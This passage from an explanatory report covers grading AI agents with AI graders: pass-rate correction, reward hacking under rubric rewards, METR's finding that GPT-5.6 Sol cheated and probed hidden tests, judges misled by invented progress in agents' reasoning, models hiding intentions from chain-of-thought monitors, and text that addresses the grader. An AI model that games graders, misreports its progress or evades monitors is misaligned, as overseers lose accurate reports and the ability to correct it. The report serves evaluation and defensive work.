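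The correction estimates how many of the 600 passes are undeserved, but not which ones. To find the bad deliverables, someone has to grade the passes again.

#### How many labels the correction needs

The 95% and 25% come from a labelled sample, so they are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines this uncertainty with that of the pass rate. If the labelled sample had 160 good deliverables and 40 bad ones, and the grader then judged 1,000 new ones, the formula would give a range of about 37% to 59% for the share of good work. Judging more new deliverables would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 bad ones in the labelled sample.

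With 100 good and 100 bad deliverables instead, the range would be about 41% to 58%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the first results to decide which kind needs more labels.

#### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new work as on the labelled sample. It still works if the share of good work changes, but the error rates may well change if a new agent makes subtler mistakes. If the grader passes 40% of the new agent's bad work instead of 25%, a pass rate of 60% means that 36% of the work is good, not 50%.

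The grader must also be able to tell good work from bad. The denominator in the formula is the share of good work that passes minus the share of bad work that passes, which is 0.70 in the example. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate then becomes 1.4 points in the result. If the denominator were 0.10, the same error would become ten points. An impossible result, such as a negative share of good work, usually means the error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

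Fiedler shows that correcting two agents' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison worse. In the biology test, the judge, Mistral Large, had a denominator of 0.38 on the Qwen answers and 0.09 on the Gemma answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with the 95% range entirely on the wrong side of zero. Even in mathematics, where the judge's error rates for the two models were not clearly different, the correction turned a near tie into a gap of 8.9 points.

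Another method did better in these tests. It starts with the share of good work in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on everything else. Suppose people judge 50% of a random sample to be good, and the grader passes 58% of that sample but 60% of all the work. The method adds part of the two-point difference, about 1.5 points here, for an estimate of 51.5%. It adds less of the difference when the grader is worse.

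In mathematics, this method's estimates were within about a point of the true gap. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the gap at about 14 points when it was actually 4.8. The method needs a labelled sample for each agent, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when that sample doesn't resemble the rest of the work.

Anyone who publishes a corrected pass rate should also report the grader's two error rates, the number of human labels used to estimate them, and which agents' work was labeled. If the grader can barely distinguish good work from bad, the human labels alone give a better estimate of the pass rate.

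## Grading work that was optimised to pass

The error rates in the previous section come from work that nobody had adjusted to suit the grader. They may not apply when an agent revises its work until the grader passes it, when a client keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts, or when a developer trains an agent on the grader's scores. All three favour good work, but they also favour bad work that the grader wrongly accepts.

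Suppose a grader passes 95% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones. Northway gives an agent 200 tasks, of which it does 100 well every time and can't do the other 100 at all. For each task, the agent submits new drafts until one passes or it runs out of attempts. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance that a task the agent can't do earns a false pass within *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Deserved passes | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
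|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 100 | 14 | 12% |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 20 | 100 | 64 | 39% |

The grader judges 95% of individual drafts correctly in every row. In practice its errors aren't independent, and a grader that rejects the same fault every time will give fewer false passes than the table shows. But an agent that reads the grader's explanations may get a false pass sooner, because each explanation shows what the grader objects to.

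Training also changes how common each fault is. Suppose a grader is perfect except that it always overlooks one fault, which appears in 1% of ordinary drafts. A test on ordinary work would find the grader 99% accurate. If training raises the fault's share to 50% of drafts, the same grader is wrong half the time.

Peng and colleagues warn that even a strong judge's errors matter when its verdicts are used as rewards. In an example they adapted from a real case, a criterion required a coding agent not to reveal its hidden instructions. The agent rightly refused to hand over a secret key, but gave one of those instructions as the reason. The judge passed it because the refusal was correct. Used as a reward, that pass would encourage the agent to keep revealing its instructions.

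### Training with rubric rewards

A program can check the answers to many mathematics problems, but not the quality of medical advice. For tasks that a program can't check, developers increasingly use *rubric rewards*. The model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores each one against a rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

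Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical requests and, separately, on 19,800 science requests. They trained on each set twice, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judged the answers but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

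Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just started to mark as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly met criteria that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all newly met criteria).

With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, meaning that by the end of training the panel judged nearly two-thirds of the newly earned credit undeserved. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

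The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted part of a compound requirement, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted an answer on the right topic when the criterion required a particular claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger grader seems to have the same weaknesses but show them less often.

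*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and found that the two scores separated during training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. On difficult medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The score from Claude then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score dropped by nearly 22 points from its peak. By then, every answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

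A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the padded answers make it more likely that the decline is real.

In both studies, true quality was unknown and the graders had many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known fault. Their grader added a bonus to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the instruction-following runs where this happened, it began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for a particular format and step 478 for self-praise. A grader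 that isn't exploited during a short training run may therefore still have an exploitable fault.

### Better answers or fuller ones

Rubric rewards can also improve a model. Wang and colleagues found that training without a planted fault raised a model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench as an outside check on their medical runs. The score was still rising at the last check with the strong grader, but with the weak one it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

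But HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so it may reward the same habits as the training. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical requests when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they were not.

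Without the rubric, the judges still rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7. That is evidence of a real gain, because the judges had no list of required points to match. But they also rated the answers 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness, so a patient who needs a short, accurate answer would be worse off.

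The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and made more false claims. This is a correlation, and the judges were models whose overall preferences nobody compared with doctors' preferences. But the pattern fits the earlier warning that a deliverable can meet every listed criterion and still be unsatisfactory.

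### Which remedies helped

In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with a stronger grader made the biggest difference. In medicine, judges without the rubric rated overall quality 2.26 points lower after training with the weak grader and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

Yang and colleagues kept the weak grader and changed the rubric during training. Their method, *rubric dropout*, drops a random share of the criteria at each step. It drops the same criteria for every answer to a given request, so the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on the steps that leave that criterion out. The table shows the scores Claude gave the largest model they trained.

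| Criteria ignored at each step | Science: best score | Science: late average | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

The late average covers steps 400 to 600. Dropout raised it by up to seven points, but the scores still fell well below their peaks. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given 67.5, ten points more than dropout's late average. In these runs, stopping at the right time helped more than dropout did. Picking the best of 30 checks slightly inflates the best score, since it is another case of selecting by a judge's score.

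Dropout works less well when several criteria state the same requirement. If two criteria state it and each is dropped half the time, both are missing on only a quarter of the steps. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes the requirement on half the steps, and this improved Claude's scores further at every model size and in both fields. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a model's answers, did worse than no remedy, with a late medical average of 27.0.

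To decide when to stop, a developer can track an independent judge's score, but Claude cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program compares how probable the model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

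The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same thing without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's score peaked at or near the last check every time, so with the weak grader that score gave no warning.

Another option is to add criteria that penalise specific tricks, though these cover only tricks someone has already noticed. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues proposed such criteria in 2025 after models misled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

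### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model passes a task by breaking the rules, the evaluator has to decide how to count that pass. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

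| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those runs | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

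Each rule measures something different. A client deciding whether to accept work should count cheating as failure, because the agent hasn't done the work in the brief. This rule can understate ability, because a model that cheated might also have managed the task honestly, or overstate it, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Counting detected cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting passes, honestly or not. Discarding the runs with detected cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

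METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different result from another evaluator. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What the grader should see

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Reading it can help a grader catch an unearned result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor when its intention to cheat appears in its chain of thought.

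An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a grader. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this by rewriting agents' reasoning in 800 records of web tasks while leaving their actions, and what they saw on each page, unchanged. This raised leading AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress misled the judges more than changing the style did. Warning the judges in their prompts and giving them more computing time reduced the effect but did not remove it.

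A grader of finished work can therefore decide each criterion from the files, tool results and logs before anyone reads the agent's reasoning. A second reader can then search the reasoning for signs of cheating. The grader should reopen the verdict if the reasoning contains an admission of cheating, but a confident account of success alone should not change it.

Showing the grader the model's reasoning during training carries another risk. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave, and developers would lose one of their best ways of noticing it. Under OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines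 don't cover models already in use.

This rule is hard to follow in practice. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

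Monitors can still read the reasoning as long as their findings don't affect the reward. Even then, developers who keep changing a model until the monitor stops flagging it are selecting for models that get past the monitor. METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

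### Safeguards against manipulation

Hiding the criteria stops an agent from writing directly to them, but training can reveal them anyway. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained saw only the request, never the rubric, and still learned what the weak grader would accept. Hidden tests can also leak. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. For a revision loop, a reasonable compromise is to show the agent most of the rubric and keep a few criteria hidden for a single final check. If the agent can revise after that check, those criteria are no longer hidden.

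A grader from another model family is useful as an independent check. The panel and Claude exposed the weak graders' errors, but neither study used them as graders during training. Training with a grader from a different family gave no protection, since the models were from the Qwen family and their graders came from OpenAI. The checking judge must also not share the training grader's weakness. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise, one model's instruction-following score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by a model, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5.

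Read-only access keeps the grader from altering the evidence, whether by mistake or because a file contains an instruction to do so. Promptfoo runs its default agent judge in an isolated, read-only folder and recommends read-only access for other setups. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest storing the agent's transcripts where nobody can change them. These measures can't stop an agent from putting misleading files in its deliverable.

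A deliverable may also contain text addressed to the grader, such as a request to approve the work. By default, Promptfoo prompts the judge to treat everything in the output and files as evidence, never as instructions. Promptfoo gives no figures for how well this works, and in the closest evidence, from *Gaming the Judge*, prompting helped only partly. An important verdict should therefore also rest on evidence the text can't change, such as a test result or a service log.

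Human spot checks have the least direct evidence behind them, since none of these training experiments tested them as a safeguard, though OpenAI recommends manual review of training data. With ten attempts per task in the Northway example, 29% of passes are false, so a person who carefully checks ten random passes has a 97% chance of finding at least one false pass. If only 2% were false, the same ten checks would have an 18% chance of finding one, and it would take about 150 checks to reach 95%. A small sample can therefore reveal that an agent has learned to exploit the grader on a large scale, but will probably miss a few bad deliverables. The checks should concentrate on passes from late in training or after many revisions, where false passes are most likely to have built up.
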